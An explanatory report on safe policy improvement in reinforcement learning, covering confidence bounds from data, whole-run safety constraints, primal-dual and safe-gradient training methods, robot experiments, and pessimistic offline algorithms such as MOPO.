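# Safe policy improvement with high-probability guarantees in reinforcement learning

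## Policies, data and two kinds of probability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act. It learns a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The operator of a plant or a robot often has a policy that works and would like a better one, but cannot let an algorithm experiment on the real equipment. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of gas turbines, where the algorithm has to learn from recordings alone and the operator can hardly judge the new policy before using it. The new policy may be worse or more dangerous than the old one.

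Researchers have developed two kinds of guarantee for a new policy, both of which hold with high probability. One is that the policy keeps the system inside a designated set of safe states. The other is that it performs at least about as well as a known baseline policy, usually the one that collected the data.

### A grid world

Both guarantees concern a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting under chance. A small one needs only six squares of ice:

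| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | ice | ice | ice |
| **Lower row** | start | hole | goal |

The squares are the states, and in each one a robot can choose among four actions: up, down, left and right. The ice slopes toward the lower row, so the robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 and slides one square down with probability 0.1. If either movement would take it off the grid, it stays where it is. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and a run ends at the goal or in the hole.

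The figures 0.9 and 0.1 are transition probabilities. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) defines the process by its states, initial state, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

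The discount factor γ makes early rewards worth more than late ones. The discounted return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t. One policy goes up from the start, right along the upper row and down into the goal. If the robot never slides off course, the reward comes on the fourth move, which is step 3 counting from 0. With γ = 0.95, the return is then 0.95³, or about 0.857. A run that ends in the hole has a return of 0.

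The value of a policy is its average discounted return over all the runs it might produce, each weighted by its probability. Nobody has to list the runs to find it, because the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected reward. In the upper right square the value is 1, since the next move is certain to reach the goal. In the upper middle square it is 0.95 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.855. Slides in the two left-hand squares only delay the agent, and working back through those squares gives a value of about 0.76 at the start.

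The policy's danger is measured separately, by how often the robot falls into the hole. The robot can slide into the hole only from the upper middle square, which every run passes through exactly once, so it falls in 10% of runs. A policy that pushed the robot against the left-hand edge forever would never let it fall, but would also never earn any reward.

### Learning from recorded moves

All this arithmetic assumed that the probabilities were known. A learning algorithm has to estimate them, and much depends on how it gets its data. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) distinguishes three arrangements. In the least restrictive, the algorithm may try any action in any state as often as it likes. More often, it can only start runs from the initial state and choose actions as it goes. In the most restrictive, called offline or batch learning, it receives only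 a fixed dataset of past moves. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) recommends offline learning where interaction would be costly or dangerous.

The algorithm can build an estimated model by counting outcomes in the dataset. If the dataset contains 100 attempts to move right from the upper middle square, and 90 of them succeeded, the estimated probability of success is 90/100 = 0.90. The obvious next step is to treat the estimated model as correct and compute the policy with the highest value in it.

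That step is risky because small errors in the probabilities can accumulate along a path, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, until the best policy in the model is no longer the best in the real environment. The search for the highest value also favours actions whose values are overestimated. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) give an extreme example in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, with a single state and 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first action returns 1 in 99% of tries, and the dataset contains 10,000 tries of it. The other 999 return 1 in only 1% of tries, and the dataset contains one try of each. About ten of these poor actions will have returned 1 on their only try, so their average reward is 1, while the good action's average is about 0.99. An algorithm that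 picks the highest average will therefore almost always pick a poor action, since the chance that none of the 999 returned 1 is about 4 in 100,000.

In general, the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the optimizer's curse, or maximization bias. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the estimated best value is too high even when the estimate for every individual policy is unbiased. It helps to evaluate the chosen policy on data not used to choose it, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) does.

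Buckman and colleagues argue that even a large dataset, less lopsided than the one in the 1,000-action example, leaves most policies poorly estimated, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. An 8×8 grid with four actions has 4⁶⁴ deterministic policies, about 3 × 10³⁸. They also proved that underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good policy is not underestimated, whereas a single large overestimate can be enough to cause a bad choice of policy. An algorithm that learns by acting has some protection, since it will try the overrated action again and lower its estimate. An algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset gets no such correction before its policy is deployed.

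### Chance in the run and error in the data

Scholl and colleagues remark that "safe" is an overloaded term in reinforcement learning. Part of the problem is that it covers two different probabilities. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with coins. Someone who wants heads and knows the bias of every coin picks the most favourable one, but may still get tails because of chance in the environment itself. Someone who does not know the biases may pick the wrong coin because of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how the environment behaves. More tosses would reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but would not make a given coin more likely to land heads.

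Each of these needs its own bound. The violation allowance, ε, is the largest permitted probability that a run of the policy leaves the safe set. If the hole is the only unsafe state in the grid world, the policy described above meets any allowance of 0.1 or more. The confidence error, δ, is the largest permitted probability that the algorithm gives a false guarantee because its data are unrepresentative.

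*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) defines a safe policy as one that keeps the system in a given safe set with high probability. Here ε bounds the probability that a run leaves the set. If the transition probabilities were known, this bound would be enough. When they are estimated from data, the full guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the policy violates the constraint with probability at most ε per run.

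Suppose that 1,000 teams each collect their own dataset from the same icy grid and run the same algorithm, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. On average, at most 50 teams get a false guarantee, and nothing limits how often their robots fall. The robots of the other 950 or more fall in at most one run in ten. No team can tell from its own data which group it is in. Before any data exist, the chance that a given team's first run ends in the hole is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%. That single figure doesn't show that failures cluster, because a team with misleading data deploys the same bad policy in every run.

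Recent work on robots uses the nested form. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and require the robot to stay in a safe set for a whole run with a specified probability. Their theorem bounds, with a second probability, how far the policies produced during training can fall short of that requirement. The second probability accounts for randomness in the sampled trial runs. The theorem adds up the allowed error over successive updates, so longer training requires a smaller error at each update. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) likewise computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation, which both hold with a confidence that the user chooses. Mestres and colleagues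 use δ for the allowed probability of a violation, while Prashant and Easwaran use it for the confidence, which is 1 − δ in this report's notation.

The baseline guarantee needs only one probability, δ, because it compares the values of two policies, and a value already averages over the chance within runs. It also allows the new policy's value to fall short of its predecessor's by up to ζ, the improvement slack. A policy can therefore satisfy the baseline guarantee and still send the robot into the hole more often than its predecessor, if it collects enough reward in the remaining runs to compensate.

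### From counts to a guarantee

To keep an error probability below δ, an algorithm needs to know how far an observed frequency can plausibly lie from the true probability. Wassily Hoeffding supplied an answer in 1963. If an event has probability p, and it occurs in a share p̂ of n independent trials, then for any margin c

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ c ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nc²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for c gives the margin

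c = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) derives this width for transition probabilities, where n is the number of times the state-action pair occurs in the data.

For the 90 successful moves out of 100, 95% confidence means δ = 0.05 and a margin of √(ln 40 / 200) ≈ 0.136. The interval runs from 0.764 to 1, since a probability cannot exceed 1. The 95% means that at least 95% of datasets collected this way would yield an interval containing the true probability. The robot's chance of falling could therefore be as high as 0.236, so 100 moves are too few to certify an allowance of ε = 0.2, although the true chance of a fall is half that. Certifying it would take 185 moves if the observed success rate stayed at 90%. In Buckman and colleagues' example, one try of a poor action gives a margin of 1.36, which is wider than the entire range from 0 to 1, so a lucky payout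 rules out no value in that range.

A real model has many probabilities, and a guarantee about a policy may depend on all of them. An 8×8 grid with four actions and four possible outcomes for each action has 1,024. If each interval had a 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 out of 1,000 could be wrong. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. To cover 1,000 probabilities with a total error probability of 0.05, the algorithm allows each one an error probability of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The margin for 90 out of 100 becomes √(ln 40,000 / 200) ≈ 0.230, so the interval now begins at 0.670.

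| Probabilities covered at once | Error allowed for each | Margin after 100 trials | Lower end for 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.136 | 0.764 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.230 | 0.670 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.296 | 0.604 |

The margin depends on the number of probabilities only through a logarithm, so a thousandfold increase in that number less than doubles the margin. Halving the margin, however, takes four times as many trials. Reducing it from 0.230 back to 0.136 takes 288 trials of each state-action pair, whereas 100 were enough for a single probability.

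Together, the intervals define an admissible set of models, which contains every environment consistent with the data at confidence 1 − δ. The real environment lies outside this set with probability at most δ. So if an algorithm shows that a policy meets its requirement in every admissible model, the policy also meets it in the real environment with probability at least 1 − δ. Galesloot and colleagues use this reasoning for safety, with Hoeffding intervals and a total error of 0.1.

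Hoeffding's inequality applies only to averages of independent, bounded quantities. Scholl and colleagues found that an earlier proof of safe improvement had applied it to values computed from an estimated model, which are not such averages. The inequality also gives wider intervals than necessary. For 90 successes in 100 trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval, an older method designed for such counts, puts the underlying probability between 0.824 and 0.951. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that better statistical methods, combined with knowledge of the model's structure, reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

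The margin above holds only when the number of trials is fixed in advance. If an algorithm keeps gathering data and recomputing the interval until it is narrow enough, each attempt is another chance of error, and the error probability of the whole procedure can rise far above δ. Kueffner and colleagues found this flaw in most earlier work on estimating the behaviour of Markov decision processes by repeated sampling, and it invalidated the correctness proofs. One repair is to divide δ among the rounds by the union bound. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that all remain valid together however long sampling continues. Their tool needed on average a fiftieth of the samples that the previous best method required.

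## What it means to stay in a safe set with high probability

A run counts as safe only if every state in it lies in the safe set. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, turn this into a requirement on a policy π. For a safe set S and a run with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, they require

Pr( s₀ ∈ S and s₁ ∈ S and … and s_T ∈ S | π ) ≥ 1 − ε

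Here T is the index of the last step, so a run has T + 1 states. The probability accounts for randomness in both the environment and the policy's choices. A run that leaves the safe set for even one step counts as a violation, just like a run that leaves and never returns. An operator can also set several requirements, such as a separate limit on the probability that a robot hits each obstacle.

### How this differs from other safety constraints

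Limiting the probability of being outside the set at each step separately is a much weaker requirement than limiting the probability of ever leaving it during the run. If a robot is safe with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of the other steps, it stays safe for 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To stay safe for all 1,000 steps with probability 0.95, it would need a probability of about 0.99995 at each step.

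When steps are dependent, the probability that a whole run stays safe can be even lower than under independence. Suppose that 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps are equally likely, and each run is outside the safe set at exactly one step, which is different for every run. Each step is then safe with probability 0.999, yet every run contains a violation. If instead one run is unsafe at every step and the others are always safe, each step is still safe with probability 0.999, but 99.9% of the runs stay safe throughout.

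Another common requirement limits the expected cumulative cost. Each unsafe step costs something, and the average total per run must stay within a budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint and explain why this one is so popular: the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so existing algorithms need little change. But an average count of unsafe steps can hide how many runs contain one. Three imaginary policies for a run of 100 steps show the difference:

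| Policy | Runs with a violation | Unsafe steps in each such run | Average unsafe steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare slip | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Rare stranding | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Constant slip | 100% | 1 | 1 |

A budget of one unsafe step per run permits a policy that briefly leaves the safe set in every run, but rules out one that rarely leaves and then gets stuck outside. Limiting the probability of leaving the safe set to ε = 0.05 rules out the first policy and permits the second. Chen and colleagues consider cumulative budgets unsuitable for tasks such as driving, where even one collision is unacceptable.

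The strictest requirement sets ε to zero. Wachi and colleagues observe that requiring safety with probability 1 usually increases safety but reduces reward. This requirement can also be impossible to meet. Paternain and colleagues simulate a robot that draws its movements from a normal distribution, so any movement is possible and there is always some chance that the robot hits an obstacle.

Wachi and colleagues call one constraint a conservative approximation of another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. They show that limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to ε is a conservative approximation of the whole-run requirement. For example, if runs average at most 0.05 unsafe steps, at most 5% of runs can contain one. They also show that a budget for cumulative cost amounts to limiting the cost of each step to the budget left over from earlier steps. Few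 of the methods they cover handle the whole-run probability directly. Most use an approximation or assume convenient properties of the environment, such as known linear dynamics.

### Doomed states

A state can be inside the safe set even when no sequence of actions can keep the system there. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a wall is 20 metres ahead, the car has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the collision. A check that looked only one step ahead would not detect the danger until the collision was unavoidable.

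The set that a policy can stay within is therefore smaller than the designated safe set. Control theorists call the largest such set the viability kernel. When the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can find it by deleting every state in which each available action carries some risk of leaving the set. This may leave other states with no safe action, so the algorithm repeats the step until there are no more states to delete.

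If the operator tolerates some risk, the computer can instead work out the best achievable probability of staying safe. Let Wₖ(s) be that probability for the next k steps, starting from state s. W₀ is 1 for every state in the safe set, and Wₖ is always 0 outside it. For a state inside the set,

Wₖ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) · Wₖ₋₁(s′)

On the icy grid, every action in the upper middle square carries at least a 10% risk of sliding into a hole, so the best achievable probability of staying safe from there is 0.9. An operator who insisted on certainty would have to exclude the square, which would also rule out the only safe route to the goal. An operator who accepted a 0.05 probability of falling into a hole per run could let the robot enter the square in at most half of its runs.

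An algorithm that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't use any of this. Wachi and colleagues mention one response, an algorithm by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel (2012) that must always be able to return to its initial safe state. Later methods gradually enlarge the set of states known to be safe.

### From an average over time to a whole run

The whole-run probability is awkward for a learning algorithm, because it does not split into separate contributions from each step as a return does. Paternain and colleagues replace it with a condition on the average over time:

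(1/(T+1)) · Σₜ Pr(sₜ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − ε/(T+1)

The theorem for runs of fixed length guarantees that any policy meeting this condition stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof has four steps.

1. Multiply both sides by T + 1. The probabilities of being safe at each step then add up to at least T + 1 − ε.
2. The probability of being unsafe at a step is 1 minus the probability of being safe. Over T + 1 steps, the probabilities of being unsafe therefore add up to at most ε.
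3. By the union bound, the probability that at least one state is unsafe is no larger than this sum, so it is at most ε.
4. All the states are therefore safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

The argument holds for any environment, even if the steps are not independent. A discounted version of the theorem covers only a limited number of steps.

Because the condition is this general, it can accept one policy and reject another with the same share of safe runs, as two policies in the table above show. With T + 1 = 100 and ε = 0.05, the required average is 1 − 0.05/100 = 0.9995. The rare slip makes 5% of runs unsafe for one step in 100, so its average is 1 − 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.9995, and it just passes. The rare stranding also makes 5% of runs unsafe, but for every step, so its average is 0.95 and it fails. To pass, it could strand the robot in no more than one run in 2,000.

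The condition is thus sufficient but not necessary. It limits the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average length of those violations. It is exact if every violation lasts one step, or if a run stops at its first violation and the unused steps count as safe. Otherwise, it becomes stricter the longer violations last.

Chen and colleagues show that a policy must have a time average of at least 1 − ε to meet the whole-run requirement, because a run that is safe throughout contributes only safe steps. In the example, a policy with an average below 0.95 fails the requirement and one with an average of 0.9995 or more meets it, but an average between those values is not enough to tell whether the policy meets it.

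### Primal-dual training

The time average has one great advantage. It is the expected value of a sum in which each safe step counts 1 and each unsafe step counts 0, so an algorithm can treat safety as a second reward. Paternain and colleagues train the policy on the combined reward

r(s, a) + λ · [ 1(s ∈ S) − c ]

where r is the original reward, 1(s ∈ S) is 1 in a safe state and 0 otherwise, c is the required average, and λ is a weight of zero or more. For any fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. After improving the policy, the algorithm measures the average share of safe steps, U, and adjusts the weight:

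λ ← max( 0, λ − η · (U − c) )

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. If the policy is less safe than required, U − c is negative and λ goes up, which gives safety more weight in the next round. If the policy is safer than required, λ goes down. In optimisation theory, the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable, hence the name primal-dual.

For many constrained problems, no value of λ leads to the right solution. The duality gap is the difference between the optimal values of the constrained problem and its dual, which replaces the constraint with a penalty weighted by λ. Paternain and colleagues proved that this gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning if the policy can be any rule for choosing actions, the rewards are bounded, and at least one policy meets the constraint with some margin. A neural network can only approximate an arbitrary rule, and the bound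 on the resulting gap grows in proportion to the approximation error. Their convergence proof assumes that each round of training ends close to the best policy for the current λ, which is hard to check in practice.

In a test of the method, a simulated robot had to cross a 10-by-10-unit square and avoid five obstacles, with a required safety level of 0.999 for each obstacle. After 40,000 updates, the weight λ had settled at 1.128 for a round obstacle in the middle, which was easy to avoid, and at 2.835 for a rectangle close to the goal, which forced a considerable detour. The resulting policy was somewhat safer than required. When the weight was instead fixed at 1.128 for every obstacle, the policy never reached the required safety. Fixing it at 2.835 for all of them made the policy safe but reduced its reward.

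These results come from 500 evaluations of each policy and are reported without confidence intervals. Even 500 runs without a collision would show, at 95% confidence, only that the policy violates the constraint in fewer than 0.6% of runs. Confirming a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a collision.

### Following the gradient of the whole-run probability

Chen and colleagues avoid the time average altogether. Most algorithms that train a neural network follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters most increases some quantity. Until their work, no such formula was available for the probability that a whole run is safe. Theirs is

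∇ Pr(run is safe) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

G is 1 if every state in the run is safe and 0 otherwise. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the action taken at step t more likely. Averaging the formula over many runs gives a direction that makes the actions from safe runs more likely.

When the algorithm estimates the gradient from a single run, any violation in that run makes G equal 0, and the algorithm learns nothing about safety from it. Chen and colleagues therefore split G into two factors at each step. The first is 1 if the run has been safe so far and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability of staying safe from the next step to the end, given the current state and action. The algorithm learns to estimate this probability, so the steps before a violation also contribute to the gradient estimate.

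The second factor also accounts for doomed states. It is 0 for every action once the car is too close to the wall, and it is low for the earlier decision to keep accelerating. The algorithm can therefore learn to avoid that decision, even though it doesn't immediately take the car out of the safe set.

Chen and colleagues prove that the split reduces the variance of the weights in the formula. Their proof leaves out the ∇ log π terms, so they describe the lower variance of the full gradient as an intuition, which their experiments support.

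One test used a simulated spacecraft that had to land softly and keep its speed below 0.9 throughout a run of up to 1,000 steps. The target was for 95% of runs to be safe. The original gradient reached 93.3% on average over ten training runs, and the two-factor version reached 95.3%. The table compares the two-factor version with other methods and adds two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tests.

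| Task and measure | No constraint | Cumulative constraint | Whole-run constraint, two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, safety | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Point robot, safety | 80.59% | 89.39% | 94.30% |
| Point robot, return | 14.79 | 5.63 | 6.76 |
| Car robot, safety | 79.88% | 89.38% | 99.06% |
| Car robot, return | 17.65 | 7.85 | 14.62 |

The theorem about time averages covers only policies that meet its strict condition, and training does not ensure that a policy meets it, so the lander's 89.0% under a cumulative constraint does not contradict the theorem. The point robot's gain in return means little because the standard deviations are about 6. The car robot's gain is more convincing. However, both the learning algorithm and the constraint differed in the Safety Gym tests, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

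Chen and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward under the exact constraint exceeds the best reward under the time-average condition by at most λ* · ε · T/(T+1), where λ* is the optimal weight for the time-average problem. If safety is easy to achieve, λ* is small and so is the possible gain.

The convergence result shows only that the probability of a safe run, averaged over all the policies produced in training, eventually reaches 1 − ε. The last policy, which an operator would probably deploy, could still have a lower probability of a safe run.

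Long runs remain difficult because their outcome depends on so many actions that the gradient estimates vary widely. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise that counts windows of consecutive steps. A window is safe only if all its steps are. Windows of one step give the time average, and a single window as long as the run gives the whole-run probability. If the expected number of unsafe windows is at most ε, the union bound again makes the whole run safe with probability at least 1 − ε. In simulations, Chen and Paternain report a better balance of return and safety than either extreme achieves.

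However, the compromise can make the condition stricter. In a run of 100 steps with windows of ten, a slip in the middle makes ten windows unsafe. The expected number of unsafe windows from the rare slip is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it fails the condition, although it passes at both extremes.

### Keeping each new policy within the constraint

Primal-dual training raises λ only after a policy has turned out to be unsafe, so policies partway through training can violate the constraint. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety during training from those that aim only for a safe final policy. The difference matters whenever a robot learns outside a simulator.

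Mestres and colleagues extend a method called robust safe gradient flow, which restricts each update so that a safe policy remains safe. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and C(θ) for the amount by which the policy exceeds its constraint. For the whole-run requirement, C(θ) is the probability of a violation minus ε, so it is zero or negative when the policy is safe enough. Let g be the direction that most improves the reward. The method looks for the direction d closest to g that satisfies a safety condition:

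minimise ½‖d − g‖² subject to α · C(θ) + ∇C(θ) · d + (β/2)‖d‖² ≤ 0

It then changes θ by h · d, where h is a small step size and α and β are positive constants. The middle term is the update's predicted effect on safety, and the last term is a margin for error in that prediction, which is larger for larger steps.

Suppose that a policy has a single parameter, that α = β = 1, that the gradient of C is 1, and that the reward favours d = 0.5. If C is −0.1, the policy is within its safety limit, and the largest permitted value of d is about 0.095. If C is 0, the policy is at its limit and d must be 0. If C is 0.1, the policy is over its limit, and d becomes about −0.106, which makes the policy safer but lowers the reward.

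With exact values of C and the gradients, and small enough steps, a policy that starts safe stays safe at every update. In practice the algorithm has to estimate them from rollouts, which are trial runs of the current policy. Mestres and colleagues calculate how many rollouts keep the sampling error below a chosen value e, except with probability δ at each update. By the union bound, all K updates stay within that error with probability at least 1 − Kδ. A policy that started safe then never exceeds its constraint by more than

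b + e + ( √m · b′ + e )² / ( 2α(β − L·h) )

Here b is the bias in the estimate of C, b′ is the largest bias in any component of its gradient, m is the number of parameters, L is a bound on how quickly the gradient of C can change, and h is the largest step size. If the policy starts unsafe, its excess shrinks towards this margin by a factor of 1 − αh at each update.

Bias is a systematic error, so more rollouts reduce e but leave b and b′ unchanged. The earlier version of the method required unbiased estimates, which ruled out proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The new bound allows for bias. An operator who knew the margin could restore full safety by tightening the constraint by that amount, but Mestres and colleagues cannot calculate the margin because they have no tight estimate of the biases in their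 experiments.

The experiments depart from the theory in other ways. Training tended to stall when the constraint was the whole-run probability, possibly because each run gives only a single yes or no, so the researchers limited a discounted cumulative cost instead. They also acknowledge that they used fewer rollouts and larger steps than the theory requires, and that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

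The settings for a walking humanoid show how loose the theorem's limit is. Training took about 520 million simulated steps, or roughly 8,000 updates, each based on 2,048 simulated robots taking 32 steps. The policy network had more than 40,000 parameters. If each component of the gradient estimate lies between −1 and 1, a sampling error of 0.1 and a total confidence error of 0.05 would require about 190 million complete runs per update. With α set to 0.00002 and β to 1, that sampling error alone would add at least 250 to the margin, but the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The theorem therefore provides no useful limit for this robot, and the evidence for its safety comes from the tests.

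Those tests used a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. While walking, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, its roll within 0.35 radians, its pitch within 0.5 radians, and its centre of pressure within the area between its ground contact points. It also learned to squat with its base no lower than 0.4 metres, and to crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 metres. The violation allowance was 0.1 per ten-second run. The drone had to stay at least 0.1 metres from obstacles and the edge of its arena, with an allowance of 0.05.

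In simulation, the humanoid violated its constraints much less often than with plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward when walking. The drone's violation rate stayed low throughout training. For crawling, the researchers lowered the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, which their analysis does not cover. Policies trained only in simulation then ran on the real robots, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

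On the squatting task, the researchers' method was safer than PPO with an adjustable λ and earned a very similar reward. It beat constrained policy optimization, an older method for cumulative costs, on both safety and reward. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well if the penalty had the right weight, but that weight varied greatly from task to task, and the researchers knew of no way to choose it in advance.

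## How penalties in discounted reward differ from a safe-set guarantee

The simplest way to discourage danger is a fixed penalty, which works like the fixed safety weights that Paternain and colleagues compared with their own method. The algorithm subtracts p from the reward at every unsafe step and then maximises the discounted return as usual:

r(s, a) − p · 1(s ∉ S)

The last factor is 1 outside the safe set and 0 inside it. Algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset often subtract a different kind of penalty:

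r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) measures the epistemic uncertainty about what action a does in state s, and λ is a weight. A danger penalty applies to a ledge that robots have fallen off a thousand times, while an uncertainty penalty applies to a corridor missing from the data, whether or not it contains a ledge. Useful theorems support both penalties, but subtracting either from discounted reward does not by itself keep the probability of leaving the safe set below a chosen ε.

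### The pessimism argument

An algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset can't correct an overrated action by trying it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, pessimism, which lowers each action's estimated value in proportion to how uncertain that estimate is.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proved that a large enough uncertainty penalty makes the value computed from an estimated model a lower bound on the real value. Let J(π) be the value of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its value in the estimated model, whose transition probabilities are T̂. The proof compares J(π) and Ĵ(π) one step at a time.

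1. Imagine that the policy makes its first k moves in the model and the rest in the real environment. Its value is J(π) when k is 0, and it approaches Ĵ(π) as k grows.
2. Raising k by one moves a single transition from the real environment to the model. The value changes by γ to the power k + 1, times the average of G(s, a) = Σₛ′ [T̂(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)] · V(s′), where V is the policy's real value function.
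3. Adding up all these changes gives Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · Ê[ Σₜ γᵗ G(sₜ, aₜ) ], where Ê is the average over runs in the model.
4. Nobody can compute G without knowing the real environment. But if every reward lies between −r_max and r_max, no value can be larger in size than r_max/(1 − γ). G is then at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the total error in the probabilities, Σₛ′ |T̂(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)|.
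5. If u(s, a) is at least as large as this total error, and λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ), then

J(π) ≥ Ê[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The right-hand side is the penalised value, J̃(π), which the algorithm can compute from the model alone. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises it, and let U(π) be the discounted total of u over a run of π in the model. For any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · U(π)

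The first step applies the lower bound, and the second holds because π̂ has the highest penalised value. The last step has a factor of 2 because the model may underestimate the value of π by up to λ · U(π), and the penalty subtracts another λ · U(π).

If π is the baseline policy, this is a guarantee of the second kind, because the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most ζ = 2λ · U(π). ζ should be small because the baseline collected the data and so mostly visits well-recorded states. More broadly, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism lets the algorithm compete with any policy that the data cover well. Without it, the dataset has to cover every policy the algorithm might choose.

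The guarantee depends on u being large enough. If u comes from Hoeffding intervals that cover all transition probabilities at once, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but the resulting penalty can be very large. After 100 attempts to move right from the upper middle square of the icy grid, the margin for the success probability is 0.136, so the total error over the two outcomes could be as much as 0.272. With γ = 0.95 and r_max = 1, λ is 19 and the penalty is about 5.2, although no run on this grid can return more than 1. An operator who knew that every value lies between 0 and 1 could justify a penalty of only 0.13.

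### From the proof to working algorithms

Neural-network models have no such intervals. The practical algorithm of Yu and colleagues trains several networks that each predict a normal distribution over the next state and reward, and it sets u to the largest predicted standard deviation. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee and leave λ for the user to choose.

MOPO had the highest average score on six of the twelve datasets tested from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. It could also do much better than the behavior in its data. When the researchers took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and rewarded jumping instead, the best recorded run earned 1,809 and MOPO's policy averaged 4,017. But on one dataset that included expert runs of a hopping robot, MOPO scored 23.7, while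 imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9. With a valid u and a small slack, the theorem would have ruled out so large a loss. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise says that MOPO should improve on the recorded policy only if its uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and λ is well chosen, and that in practice it often fails to match expert data.

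Other methods avoid estimating uncertainty and lower the values directly. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the value of each state at every update by

−α · [ d(s)/d_D(s) − 1 ]

Here d_D(s) is state s's share of the dataset, d(s) is its share of the states where the algorithm is meant to be cautious, and α is a weight. In practice, these states are the ones a learned model predicts one step ahead under the new policy. States that are rarer in the data than in this group lose value, and the others gain value.

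Chen, Yan and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is a "ζ-safe policy improvement", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its return is at most ζ below that of the policy in the data. ζ is a sampling-error term minus the improvement that the new policy achieves in the estimated model. The formula includes no set of safe states, so "safe" refers only to return. The adjustment can also raise a dangerous state's estimated value. For example, if an unsafe state makes up 2% of the data and 1% of the second group, each update adds 0.5α to its value, unless the reward already includes a separate penalty for danger.

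In *DOMAIN*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also consider neural uncertainty estimates unreliable. Their method lowers values most where simulated data seem least accurate, and it raised the average D4RL score by 1.8% over earlier algorithms. Its improvement guarantee is also about return.

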